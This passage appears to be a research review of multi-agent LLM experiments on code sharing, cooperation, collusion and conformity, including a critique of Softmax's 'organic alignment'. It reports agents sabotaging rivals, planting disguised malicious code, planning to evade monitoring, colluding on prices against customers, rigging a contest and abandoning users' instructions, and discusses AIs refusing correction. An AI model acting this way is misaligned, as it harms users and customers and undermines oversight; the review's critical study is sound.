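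It tracked what fraction of the agents' pull requests, or proposed changes to the common code, the groups accepted and merged. It also measured how much agents worked in the same files. If an agent wrote a fraction *p* of a file, others wrote 1 − *p*. The agent's code-sharing score averages this second fraction over all its files, giving more weight to files where it wrote a larger share:

sharing = Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / Σ *p*

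An agent that wrote 90 per cent of one file and 10 per cent of another scores (0.09 + 0.09)/1, or 0.18. If it wrote half of each, it scores 0.5, and if it was the only author of its files, it scores 0.

| Models | Merged work | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Low, and much lower in larger groups | Agents worked in the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | High | Very low, as most agents kept their files to themselves |
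| Sonnet 5 | High | Relatively high |

Groups of 80 Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but dealt with few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by avoiding joint work. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes.

No model or prompt produced a good game. The games ran too fast or too slowly for people, had confusing interfaces and were hard to learn. The smallest groups had ten agents, so the trial also doesn't show whether any group did better than one agent would have alone. The differences in coordination depended on the model, which suggests that they came mainly from each model's training and not from anything the agents learned from one another in 12 hours. Groups may also fail to use knowledge that a member already has, as Anthropic found in a separate test that divided the relevant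 facts among four agents.

### Sharing improvements to code

The best evidence that sharing itself makes a difference comes from Weng and colleagues, who compared their system of selection and shared records, described earlier, with a similar one in which each agent saw only its own records. Both systems produced the same number of agents and switched from a weaker to a stronger Claude model at the same stage of the run.

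With sharing, the best agent solved 71.0 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software repairs, compared with 56.7 per cent without sharing. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the scores were 88.3 and 68.3 per cent. The first agents in the sharing system had scored 20.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 38.2 per cent on Polyglot, but part of that rise must be due to the stronger model.

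The SWE-bench Verified scores of 71.0 and 56.7 per cent may come from different sets of tasks, which would make the comparison less even than it looks. Weng and colleagues tested most agents on up to 60 tasks and only the leading ones on the full set of 500. A score of 71.0 per cent matches 355 tasks out of 500, but no whole number of tasks out of 500 gives 56.7 per cent, while 34 out of 60 does. The third-best agent with sharing scored 63.3 per cent, or 38 out of 60, which is four tasks more than the best agent without sharing. That difference could easily be due to chance.

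The gap on Polyglot, equivalent to 53 versus 41 tasks out of 60, is harder to dismiss. But another run of either system might turn out differently, because early discoveries affect everything that follows. Repeating the comparison would be expensive, since a full run cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench Verified and $1,500 on Polyglot.

Weng and colleagues also traced how the improvements spread. They identified nine useful additions to the agents' tools. The best agent in the sharing system had eight of them, five of which came from different parents. The best agent without sharing had five. Other agents in its system had discovered the missing four, but in separate lines of descent, so the discoveries never reached it. The sharing system showed collective learning in the sense defined earlier, because later agents could do more because of what earlier ones had found.

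In another test, the researchers deliberately damaged an agent's code and paired it with an undamaged relative. Over five trials, damaged agents with a partner repaired the fault after an average of 1.4 rounds, while those working alone took 5. The help was fairly simple, since the partner's records came from an agent whose code worked.

Weng and colleagues also report that their agents matched or beat the best human-designed systems, which scored 71.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 52.0 per cent on Polyglot. Those systems ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 rather than a Claude model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design.

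### Groups that had a task

In all these experiments, people set the agents' goals. Weng and colleagues also used a formula to pair the agents, rather than letting them choose partners. Reed and colleagues left the use of the journal and feed up to the agents, but gave them 34 exercises to solve. Because these systems were orchestrated and gave the agents limited freedom, the results may not carry over to a free-formed collective.

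A set task gives researchers something to measure and usually a way to tell good contributions from bad ones. Programs can be tested, and in Anthropic's search a separate agent rejected invalid findings. Without such a check, agents may share mistakes as readily as discoveries. The mistaken bug reports in the AI Village, for example, came from a week when the agents chose their own goals.

Instructions that are too narrow can keep agents from finding useful things. The 45 agents in Anthropic's search had a fixed goal but could decide where to look, and about half of the flaws they found were in code that the independent agents had not been told to search.

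## Can interaction teach agents to cooperate?

Agents that share useful code may still cheat one another or people. Supporters of free interaction hope that it will also teach agents to cooperate, which means giving up a private gain for a larger shared benefit. The company Softmax has based its whole approach to AI safety on this hope. The evidence so far is mixed. Agents with a history of friendly conversation gave more in a money game than agents without one, but in longer games many agents learned from experience to leave the work to others. Some groups cooperated very well at the expense of customers or users.

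### Softmax and organic alignment

Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch and former interim chief executive of OpenAI, founded Softmax in San Francisco with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. Core Memory's *Exclusive Emmett Shear Is Back With Softmax* describes the company as a ten-person start-up that is part research laboratory and part business.

Softmax's mission statement, *Align to flourish*, describes organic alignment as a process in which individuals who depend on one another take on a shared goal, the flourishing of the whole group. It compares such a group to a body, in which liver cells and muscle cells do different work from day to day but all serve the organism. Softmax sees the same process in animal packs, families and nations, and wants a mathematical theory of it that engineers can apply to AI.

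According to Softmax's mission statement, most AI companies practise hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. This works until the person or the rules are wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI grows smarter than whoever instructs it. It would therefore work best while AI is weak and people need it least. An organically aligned agent would keep learning what its group needs, and Softmax expects it to get better at aligning itself as it grows smarter.

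Smarter agents will not necessarily align themselves better, because being able to cooperate does not make an agent willing to. A smarter agent can work out more accurately what its group needs, and also how to exploit the group. Loyalty to the group carries a similar risk to obedience. An AI that only obeys will also obey mistaken orders, and when a group is mistaken, its most loyal members will do the most damage.

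Softmax plans to train agents by reinforcement learning in simple, game-like worlds, where they first learn to align with one another in small groups. Each successful group then counts as a larger agent, and training continues at the next level through interactions between these groups. After several rounds, the agents should be able to align organically with people. As in hide-and-seek, every agent learns from others that are still learning, but here it has to find a useful role among them instead of a way to defeat them.

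Agarwal (2026), in *Red Button, Blue Button*, explains why Softmax thinks ordinary training won't teach this. The essay starts from a poll that spread on Twitter. Everyone presses one of two buttons. People who press red survive whatever happens, while people who press blue survive only if more than half of everyone presses blue. If a fraction *b* presses blue, the fraction who die is

deaths = *b* if *b* ≤ ½, and 0 if *b* > ½

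Nobody dies if everyone presses red or if 51 per cent press blue, but if 49 per cent press blue, everyone who pressed blue dies. Red is never the worse choice for a person who wants only to survive. If they want everyone to survive, the right choice depends on what the others will do, which the rules of the poll don't determine.

Agarwal reports that AI models leaned towards blue when they answered quickly and towards red when they reasoned at length, although small changes in wording could change the answer. The suggested explanation is that models pick up cooperative habits from human text and from their training as assistants, while training on mathematics and code teaches them to look for the best move with everyone else's choices held fixed. Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that models trained to reason became free-riders, benefiting from other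 players' contributions without contributing themselves.

Softmax's remedy is to have agents practice in multi-agent worlds where bargaining and reputation have real consequences. Agarwal compares this to how models learned to program. They could write code after reading a lot of it, but they became much more reliable once developers ran the models' code during training and rewarded the models when it worked.

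However, a program passes or fails its test regardless of what other programs do. In a world of agents, each agent's reward depends on what the others do, so a group can score highly by behaving in ways that outsiders would reject, as a price cartel does. Agarwal concedes that cooperation in nature and society has done harm as well as good, producing cancers, slavery and factory farming, and that agents in such worlds might get better at hiding their motives.

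These essays offer arguments rather than results. Softmax's list of its own writing, *Essays and research*, had eight entries by October 2026, and none of the titles or summaries mentions an experiment. Bloomin and Shear wrote the two newest. *Origins of Trust* starts from the premise that every alignment plan ends with AI systems that people trust, and contrasts two theories of where that trust comes from. *The Field of AI Alignment* surveys the main approaches, who funds them, and where each is weakest.

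Softmax also runs leagues in which people and their coding agents build players for multiplayer games, study the matches and try to climb the rankings. The company says that the cooperation and negotiation agents learn there carry over into the real world, but gives no measurements with the claim. Players climb the rankings by winning, so they will learn to cooperate only in games where cooperating helps them win, and they may stop when it no longer does. A fair test would take agents trained in such games and agents trained on ordinary tasks, and compare how they treat strangers in a game that is new to all of them.

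### Tools or beings

The proposal also rests on a view of what AI systems are. Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear* summarizes Shear's aim as AI that genuinely cares about its local community instead of following rigid rules. In a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares Beyond Control and Steering*, he argues that a highly capable AI may be a being, that treating it as a tool could therefore be catastrophic, and that a safe AI must be able to refuse harmful requests.

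Shear debated these claims with Séb Krier of Google DeepMind in a conversation that also appeared as The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?* (2025). One issue was whether controlling advanced AIs could become something like slavery if they have values of their own. Krier took the more conventional view that developers are building tools and that it is reasonable to want those tools to follow instructions. If AI is a tool, correcting it or switching it off wrongs nobody, and the people who deploy it remain responsible for what it does.

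The disagreement has less effect on safety than it seems to. Developers already train assistants to refuse some harmful requests, which doesn't require believing that the assistant is a being. The harder case is an AI that refuses to let people correct it. An agent that cares about its community might refuse correction with good intentions if it misjudged what the community needs.

If AIs are beings, social life might be good for them, which would be a reason to allow free interaction even if it made no agent more useful. Behaviour alone is poor evidence of such an interest. At a cocktail party staged by Lai and colleagues, agents increasingly invited partners they already knew, and the share of different agents among their recent invitations fell by about one percentage point per round. We would assume that a person who did this enjoyed the company, but a language model may do it because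 people do so in its training data, or because the familiar partner's name is already in its context. It's also unclear what would have the interest, since many agents run on the same weights and their contexts are short-lived.

### A public goods game after the party

Whether agents are beings or not, researchers can test whether they become more generous after socializing. Lai and colleagues did this with a public goods game. Two agents receive $100 each and decide how much to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.3 and divides it equally. An agent that gives *c*, and whose partner gives *p*, ends with

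100 − *c* + 0.65(*c* + *p*)

Each dollar an agent gives costs it 35 cents and brings its partner 65 cents. The table shows what the agent ends with.

| | Partner gives $100 | Partner gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives $100 | $130 | $65 |
| Agent gives nothing | $165 | $100 |

An agent earns more by giving nothing, whatever its partner does. But if both agents give nothing, each ends with $100 when it could have had $130.

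The agents ran on Claude 2.1, a model from 2023. Newly started agents, which had not talked to anyone, gave $72.5 on average. In pairs that had often talked to each other at the party, each agent gave $87.8, and in pairs that had talked only to others, each gave $97. If both players gave these amounts, each would end with $121.8, $126.3 or $129.1 respectively, so the party would raise each player's payoff by $4.5 to $7.3.

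The researchers then introduced a malicious player that gave nothing. They measured how much a normal agent cut its giving after meeting this player, and how much a third agent did so after playing with the normal one. They repeated each game 20 times.

| Agents | Giving before and after meeting the free-rider | Giving before and after meeting an agent that had met the free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| Newly started | $72.5, then $34 | $80, then $27 |
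| From the party, group A | $100, then $79.75 | No effect |
| From the party, group B | $100, then $86.75 | No effect |

Newly started agents cut their giving by 53 per cent after meeting the free-rider, while agents from the party cut theirs by only 20 and 13 per cent. Lai and colleagues suggest that the party had created trust and norms of cooperation, which kept selfish behaviour from spreading. In the game logs, one agent justified giving $100 by praising the commitment to the greater good that its partner had shown in their earlier talks.

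The evidence comes from very few agents. The party had ten guests, all copies of one model, and the researchers tested two pairs and two groups of three. One agent was in both pairs and both groups, and it was the one that met the free-rider in each group. Repeating its game 20 times is more like asking one person the same question 20 times than asking 20 people. This agent gave $100 before meeting the free-rider. If it also gave $100 in the first comparison, the partner it had often talked to gave only about $76, hardly more than a newly started agent.

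The party's tone may also explain its effect. Lai and colleagues found that the conversations were exclusively positive, even sycophantic, which they attribute to how developers train models. The agents from the party had many pages of this text in their contexts, while the newly started agents had none. Any long text in praise of cooperation might have had the same effect. The two agents that had never met gave the most, which is easier to explain by tone than by trust between particular partners. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers could have given new agents a party transcript.

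Lai and colleagues repeated their simulations with Claude 3 Opus and reported consistent results. But the experiment shows only that a friendly context can make agents more generous for a few rounds of a game with imaginary money.

### What agents learn over many rounds

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied longer interaction, in which strategies could pass from one generation of agents to the next. In its game, an agent decides how much of its resources to donate, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Agents could see how their partners had recently treated others. The most successful agents of each generation survived, and newcomers could learn from their strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents cooperated much more successfully than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which did better than groups of GPT-4o agents. When agents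 could spend resources to punish others, only the Claude groups benefited. Results also varied between runs of the same model. The models are now old, but the study was an early sign that the same social process can lead to cooperation with one model and not with another.

In October 2026, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, tested eight recent models in games where selfish behaviour pays. They define such games precisely. With *N* players, let *C*(*k*) be the average return of an agent that cooperates when *k* of the others do, and *D*(*k*) the return of one that doesn't cooperate. The game is a social dilemma if

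*C*(*N*−1) > *D*(0) and *C*(*N*−1) > *C*(0)

and if *D*(*k*) > *C*(*k*) when few others cooperate, when many do, or both. In words, everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does, and a cooperator does better among cooperators than alone, but at least sometimes an individual gains by not cooperating. The public goods game qualifies, because $130 is more than both $100 and $65, while a selfish player gets $100 instead of $65 against a selfish partner and $165 instead of $130 against a generous one.

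The first of the two games, OpenCleanup, is also about a public good. Five agents collect apples, which grow only while a shared river is clean enough. An agent that cleans the river helps everybody but has less time to pick apples. In the second, OpenHarvest, the agents share an orchard. A picked apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby, so agents that pick too fast destroy the orchard.

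Both games have hidden rules that the agents must discover by experiment. In OpenCleanup, an agent picks up two tools in order, which gives 16 possible pairs. Seven of the pairs clean or break down particular kinds of waste and the rest do nothing. The number of ways to assign the seven effects is

16! / 9! = 57,657,600

so an agent can't rely on having seen the solution in its training data. Each team played five trials of up to 400 steps with the same map and rules. Between trials, an agent kept a record of the rules it had discovered, summaries of the earlier trials and a short list of lessons that it wrote itself. The agents could see one another nearby but could not communicate.

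The agents did learn. Almost every model earned more in the second trial of OpenCleanup than in the first, but several then declined. To see how widely a team shared the cleaning, Guo and colleagues calculated the effective number of cleaners,

1 / Σ *s*ᵢ²

where *s*ᵢ is agent *i*'s share of the team's cleaning. If all five do the same amount, the number is 5. If one does 60 per cent and each of the others 10 per cent, it is 2.5.

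This number fell over the trials for every model except the small Qwen3.5-4B, which probably just took longer to master the tools. This isn't necessarily bad, because some agents may specialize in cleaning while others pick. Teams running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B seem to have divided the work this way, since their total cleaning and returns stayed high. But teams running on GPT-6 Sol and three other models cleaned less overall and earned less. An agent that had seen others cleaning wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." It saw only its own rewards, so it could easily credit a good harvest to its own picking.

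In OpenHarvest, every team ate the last apple before the trial ended. Claude Opus 5.5 teams kept the orchard going much longer than other teams because they waited for apples to grow back, and they did this best in the second trial. From the third trial on, nearly all of these agents concluded that waiting was pointless because others would take the apples. The others were copies of the same model, and by not holding back, each copy confirmed what the rest had written in their notes.

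Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one team. In OpenCleanup, the Claude Opus 5.5 agent noticed that the others had almost stopped cleaning and did more of it itself. The mixed team collected more apples than any team of identical agents except the all-Claude team, but the Claude agent earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In OpenHarvest, the Claude agent noted, "Apples held back mostly go to others," and began to eat quickly too. The orchard died as early as in the teams without Claude.

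These results count against the idea that agents will gradually come to cooperate if left together. The agents had memory, repeated contact and an obvious common interest, yet many learned to free-ride. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), which tested older models on shared resources, also found that groups often used up the resource. However, Guo and colleagues tried only three sets of rules per model, and their game was an especially hard test because the agents couldn't communicate, whereas people who share a pasture or a fishery can talk. The models' weights also stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if agents trained for a long time in such worlds, as Softmax proposes.

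### Sellers who cooperate against their customers

Communication doesn't solve the problem if it helps agents cooperate for the wrong purpose. In Anthropic's August 2026 trials, three to eight agents sold the same goods, bought at the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximize its own profit. In this kind of market, which economists call Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers should undercut one another until prices are close to cost.

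Suppose four sellers pay $10 for an item, charge $15 and share 100 customers equally. Each makes a profit of 25 × $5, or $125. A seller that cuts its price to $14 attracts all the customers and makes 100 × $4, or $400, until the others respond. If they keep undercutting each other, the price falls to about $10 and nobody makes a profit. The sellers therefore face a social dilemma. If they cooperate by keeping the price at $15, the customers together pay $500 more than they would at cost.

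When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had agreed on minimum prices. Without a direct channel, they matched prices to the cent by watching a public list of offers. Anthropic classes this as collusion too, but identical prices are not enough to prove it, because fierce competition also brings prices together, near cost. Its account doesn't include the price levels, which would help readers to judge.

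These sellers did well by the measures used in cooperation experiments. They quickly trusted one another, formed a rule and kept to it, giving up an immediate gain. The cartel would count as a success in an experiment that recorded only the agents' own returns.

### Three agents with conflicting orders

Anthropic also studied what agents do when their instructions make cooperation difficult. It told three copies of a model to convert the same Python program on a shared machine, but assigned each copy a different target language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 trials per model and watched each one for four hours.

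Every model soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing its work and responded with sabotage. Agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes and planted malicious code that appeared to come from another agent. One Opus 4.6 agent, told to use Rust, planned to disguise its program as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring software would leave it alone.

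In some runs, one agent ended the conflict by force, locking the others out. In others, all but one agent gave up, the agents agreed to a truce, or the conflict was still going on after four hours. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of their runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were unresolved after four hours.

The 98 per cent figure measures how the runs ended, not how peaceful they were. In some runs with Mythos 5, an agent won by force, then undid what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that its most capable models could also take forceful action faster, and concludes that the ability to cooperate is separate from other abilities. This conclusion is a problem for Softmax's expectation that smarter agents will align themselves better.

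In the best cases, agents realized that their rivals had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They removed their malicious code, left apologies and asked a person to decide. The agents learned something about one another during such a run, but each run started afresh, and all the models faced the same situation. The large differences must therefore come mainly from the models themselves, as in the game-building trial and probably in Emergence World.

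Anthropic tested only its own models here, in an unusual situation where no compromise could satisfy all three orders. Its conclusion is surprisingly close to Softmax's. Anthropic argues that neither greater intelligence nor the alignment of individual agents produces coordination by itself, and it calls for environments that put social pressure on agents, as evolution did on people. It also wants new institutions for agents, which currently have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

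### Whom does cooperation serve?

A truce can also work against people outside the group. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to decide which language performed best. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing them for that reason. After it won, the other two handed over the program and abandoned their users' instructions. This was better than sabotage, but the agents had settled a question that belonged to the users, and one agent had biased the method in its own favour.

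Organic alignment has the same problem, because it directs an agent towards the good of its group but doesn't by itself give a reason for the group to include people. Softmax plans to bring people in at the last stage, after agents have learned to cooperate with one another, though people already take part in its game leagues. The comparison with cells doesn't supply the missing reason either. Cells in a body cooperate partly because they share almost all their genes, and an animal whose cells cooperate perfectly may still prey on other animals. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Alignment first intelligence later*, one commenter worried that organically aligned AIs might come to see people as parasites on their group.

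Softmax could reply that agents and people will depend on one another, so a flourishing group will need both. Agents would then have a reason to cooperate with people for as long as they needed human help. If agents could eventually do without that help while people still depended on them, only values that persisted after the original reason for them was gone would protect people. Experimenters could look for such values by letting agents gain from harming someone who cannot reward or punish them. In the pricing game, for example, they could check whether agents that had learned to be good partners still colluded against customers.

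Even values that include everyone may not be enough to protect a group if attacking is easier than defending. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 agents share a group's values and that a single hostile agent can destroy the group. The chance that a random group of 1,000 agents contains no hostile one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the group can survive up to five hostile agents, its chance of being safe rises to more than 99.9 per cent, even though the agents' values are the same.

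The two apple games show a milder version of this difference, with selfish players instead of attackers. One willing agent could keep the river clean enough for a whole team, but an agent that held back in the orchard could not save it while four others were stripping it. Steady generosity also loses money when the next partner is selfish too. In the public goods game, suppose an agent has met one free-rider and then meets another. An agent from the party that still gave $86.75 would end with about $70, while a newly started agent that had cut its giving to $34 would end with $88.

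The group therefore needs both good values and a way to recognize and exclude selfish or hostile members. Agarwal accepts this and imagines a world of agents constrained by reputation, audits and institutions. But someone has to run the audits and decide what happens to an agent that fails one, which brings back some of the hierarchy that organic alignment was supposed to replace.

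## Do agents in groups become alike and repeat one another's errors?

Lai and colleagues staged their cocktail party partly to support another claim, that free conversation turns identical agents into a varied group. The ten agents had the same instructions and differed only in their names, L1 to L10. In each of the 30 rounds, they could invite one another to chat with no assigned topic, and each conversation lasted until an agent left.

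Lai and colleagues called two agents a tight pair if they talked more than five times, and a loose pair if they talked less often. They converted the conversations into embeddings and measured how far each pair's were from the average of all conversations in the same ten rounds. This distance grew by about 0.002 per round for tight pairs and shrank by about 0.001 for loose pairs. The researchers conclude that tight pairs developed interests of their own, while loose pairs came to talk about much the same things.

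But tight pairs can all move away from the average in the same direction, without becoming different from one another. In the only party conversation that Lai and colleagues print in full, L3 and L5 start with technology and human values but soon exchange phrases about grace, sacred questioning and the soul, and praise each other's eloquence. If the other tight pairs adopted the same style while loose pairs kept to plainer talk, the measure would have risen just as it did. Comparing the tight pairs with each other would have shown whether this happened. In a rerun with Claude 3 Opus, loose pairs also moved away from the average, at half the speed of tight pairs.

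### Writing sentences after the party

The agents then did a writing exercise with five questions. For each question, they had to write five different sentences of under 40 words, each using the same seven words, such as "moonlight", "ocean", "enigma" and "journey". Before answering, they brainstormed in pairs. In one version they chose their own partners, and in another the researchers paired each agent with one it had hardly talked to. For comparison, a single agent that had not been at the party answered the same questions many times.

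The variance in the table is measured across the sentences' embeddings, and it is higher when the sentences differ more in meaning. A sentence was valid if it was coherent, contained all seven words, kept to the limit and did not duplicate another.

| Who wrote the sentences | Variance | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent, asked repeatedly | 0.078 | 82.3% |
| Pairs that chose each other | 0.091 | 94.7% |
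| Pairs matched by the researchers | 0.110 | 93.2% |

The extra variety in the self-chosen pairs may be chance. If free pairing had no effect, a difference at least that large would turn up about one time in four (*p* = 0.254). Only the matched pairs, where people overrode the agents' choice of partner, were clearly more varied than the single agent (*p* = 0.001). With Claude 3 Opus, by contrast, the self-chosen pairs were significantly more varied than the single agent. Matching added no further variety, perhaps because almost every agent had by then talked to every other, leaving few strangers to match.

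The rise in valid answers is solid, but diversity isn't needed to explain it, since a partner can point out a missing word. Lai and colleagues also didn't test pairs of agents that had never been at a party. Such pairs might have done just as well, in which case the exercise is evidence for working in pairs but little evidence about free socializing.

### Thirty agents, one idea

Anthropic found much less variety in its August 2026 trials. In an early version of the game-building trial, 30 agents came online at the same time, and 18 of them each created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop where agents could write about anything, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer,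 which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, yet those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their model, scaffolding and context. Agents that share all three will tend to act the same, even when they are free to choose among many options.

This matters most when the choice is a mistake. Take 30 agents that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time (the numbers are invented). On average three of them are wrong, whether or not they resemble one another. What changes is how much the number varies from one occasion to the next. If *n* is the number of agents, *p* the chance that each is wrong, and *r* the correlation between any two agents' errors, the variance of the number of errors is

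*n* *p* (1 − *p*) [ 1 + (*n* − 1) *r* ]

With independent agents (*r* = 0), the standard deviation of the number of errors is 1.6, so more than eight errors at once is very rare. With *r* = 0.5, it rises to 6.5. With *r* = 1, all 30 agents are wrong together 10% of the time, and none are wrong the rest of the time. Thirty errors on the same day may ruin an organization that can easily handle three.

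One of Anthropic's experiments produced a failure of this kind. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, had no other way to coordinate, and quickly set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One agent doing this might have gained a little at the others' expense, but they all did it, and one run ended with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about one job per 20,000 requests. Agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. They could talk beforehand, and they all chose the same strategy, betraying one another at the same moment.

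Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claudes. Posts on Moltbook remained very varied, which fits this expectation. The 30 agents with the branch name shared one model, one prompt and one starting time, so they were about as alike as agents can be. However, agents with different owners may still face the same event, such as an outage or a sudden fall in prices, which then takes up much of every agent's context. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents agree on procedures, though it adds that this depends on the model and its instructions. Some collisions have a simpler remedy, such as having the software add each agent's number to the names of its branches.

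### Trusting a liar and ignoring a witness

Agents that start out with different information can also make the same mistakes because of what they tell one another. Anthropic tested two ways this happens.

In the first test, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions about things it couldn't see for itself, such as which of two routes to take. Its only information came from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that this was possible. The agent could detect the lies because the scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. Anthropic compared the agent with two simple rules, one that trusted every report and one that ignored the liar once two other scouts had contradicted it. As the scout lied more often, Claude Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Newer models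 generally did better.

The second test used what psychologists call a hidden profile. Suppose four agents have to hire either Ana or Ben. All four know the same two facts in Ana's favour, and each also knows one fact in Ben's favour that the others don't. Each agent therefore knows two facts for Ana and one for Ben, but if they pooled everything, they would have four for Ben and two for Ana. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model in which groups of four agents discussed problems like this about hiring, investment and property, and then voted.

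Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority in about 85 per cent of the episodes. Groups of the other models did so in between 17 and 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the problems were easy. Four agents voting by coin toss would have produced a majority for the better option 31 per cent of the time (5/16), so some of these models did worse than chance after discussion. That is possible because the facts everybody shared pointed to the wrong answer. Human groups have the same weakness. Members tend to discuss what they all know, and a person with a decisive fact either keeps it back or gives up once the others seem to agree.

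These errors are opposites, so no general instruction about trust can fix both. An agent that doubts its colleagues more will catch more liars but also dismiss more honest witnesses. Anthropic argues that trust has to depend on the circumstances, and that people manage this largely through institutions. For example, a court discounts testimony from someone with an interest in the outcome but protects a lone witness.

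Each test is also easier than what a real group would face. The liar's reports overlapped with honest ones, and in the hidden profile nobody lied. If a group contains both a liar and a lone witness, each may make a claim that no other member can check, so the others can't tell which one is lying. Both failures have occurred in the AI Village. The group first believed o3's invented list of 93 contacts, which access to the original evidence would have exposed. Later, even original evidence, in the form of timestamped logs, failed to establish what an agent had said.

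### A group bias that no single agent has

Interaction can also create a shared preference that wasn't there before. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), 24 copies of a model played a naming game. At each step, two randomly picked agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent saw a record of its own last five games. Its prompt did not mention a wider population or ask for agreement within it.

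All four models tested still reached a convention, with every agent using the same letter, and three of them did so within 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents also agreed. This is not very surprising, since the agents earned points for matching. The more important finding is that some letters won far more often than others, even though all ten were equally good and the software shuffled the list every time.

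Groups sometimes settle on a letter because each agent preferred it from the start. When the list included the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly began with A, and A always won. But a group can also develop a bias when its members have none. Ashery and colleagues showed this by cutting the list to two letters, Q and M. An agent running on Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 first moves, which is indistinguishable from an even split. After its first game, the agent nearly always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't, and its second choice was still balanced overall.

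The imbalance appeared at the third choice. Agents that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M 84.8 per cent of the time. If agents treated the two letters alike, they would choose Q just as often after the reverse history (Q against M, then M against Q), but they chose it only 45.1 per cent of the time. Averaged over the likely histories, M's share rose to 56.3 per cent. Each additional M made the next agent to play M more likely to find a match and stay with it, so a small lead could grow into a convention.

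A developer who tests one agent at a time would miss such a bias, so Ashery and colleagues want tests of whole groups. The bias is harmless when the agents are only choosing letters, but the researchers propose extending the experiment to conventions about gender, race and other sensitive matters.

Once a population had settled on a letter, the researchers added agents that always used the other one. A large enough group of these agents could convert everybody else. The size needed depended on the model and on which letter the population started with, and ranged from 2 per cent, or about one agent in a population of 48, to 67 per cent. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter even without these added agents. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was 25 per cent. Each population consisted of copies of one model, and different models favoured different letters, so the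 experiment doesn't show whether the biases would cancel out in a mixed population.

### Retelling and drift

Something similar happens when agents pass a text along a chain, each rewriting the previous agent's version. Lai and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind by Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), which found that language models have human-like biases in what they pass on, including a bias towards gender stereotypes. Even a mild preference has a large effect over many retellings. If a stereotyped detail has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each retelling and a neutral one has an 80 per cent chance, their chances of surviving ten retellings are 35 and 11 per cent. The final text would contain mostly stereotyped details, although no single agent changed much. In Liu's chains of notes, agents likewise lost information mainly by summarizing summaries.

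A conversation between two copies of a model is also a kind of chain, because each reply becomes the prompt for the next. Anthropic's 2025 system card (a public safety report) for Claude Opus 4 describes conversations between two copies that had no task. According to Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out*, the conversations opened with prompts like "You have complete freedom", and in 90 to 100 per cent of them the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own nature. The copies then thanked each other profusely, and many reached what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state of mystical phrases, emojis and near-silence. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the experiments recalls that basically all the conversations followed this course.

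Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do this. A set task reduced the drift but didn't always prevent it. In audits where Opus 4 had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, it entered the same state within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of interactions. One of these began with plans for darknet sites and cryptocurrency laundering and ended with Buddhist sayings. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns on average, and Nautilus reports that these shorter exchanges typically stopped before the spiritual stage. The full drift therefore seems to happen only when software keeps the conversation going after the copies would have ended it.

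Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* gives a plausible explanation for why conversations between two copies of Claude drift towards certain themes. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, open-minded and curious, which left it slightly inclined towards such themes. The inclination hardly shows when Claude talks to a person, but when two copies talk, each reply goes a little further than the message before it. An image changes in a similar way when an AI system repeatedly recreates its own picture.

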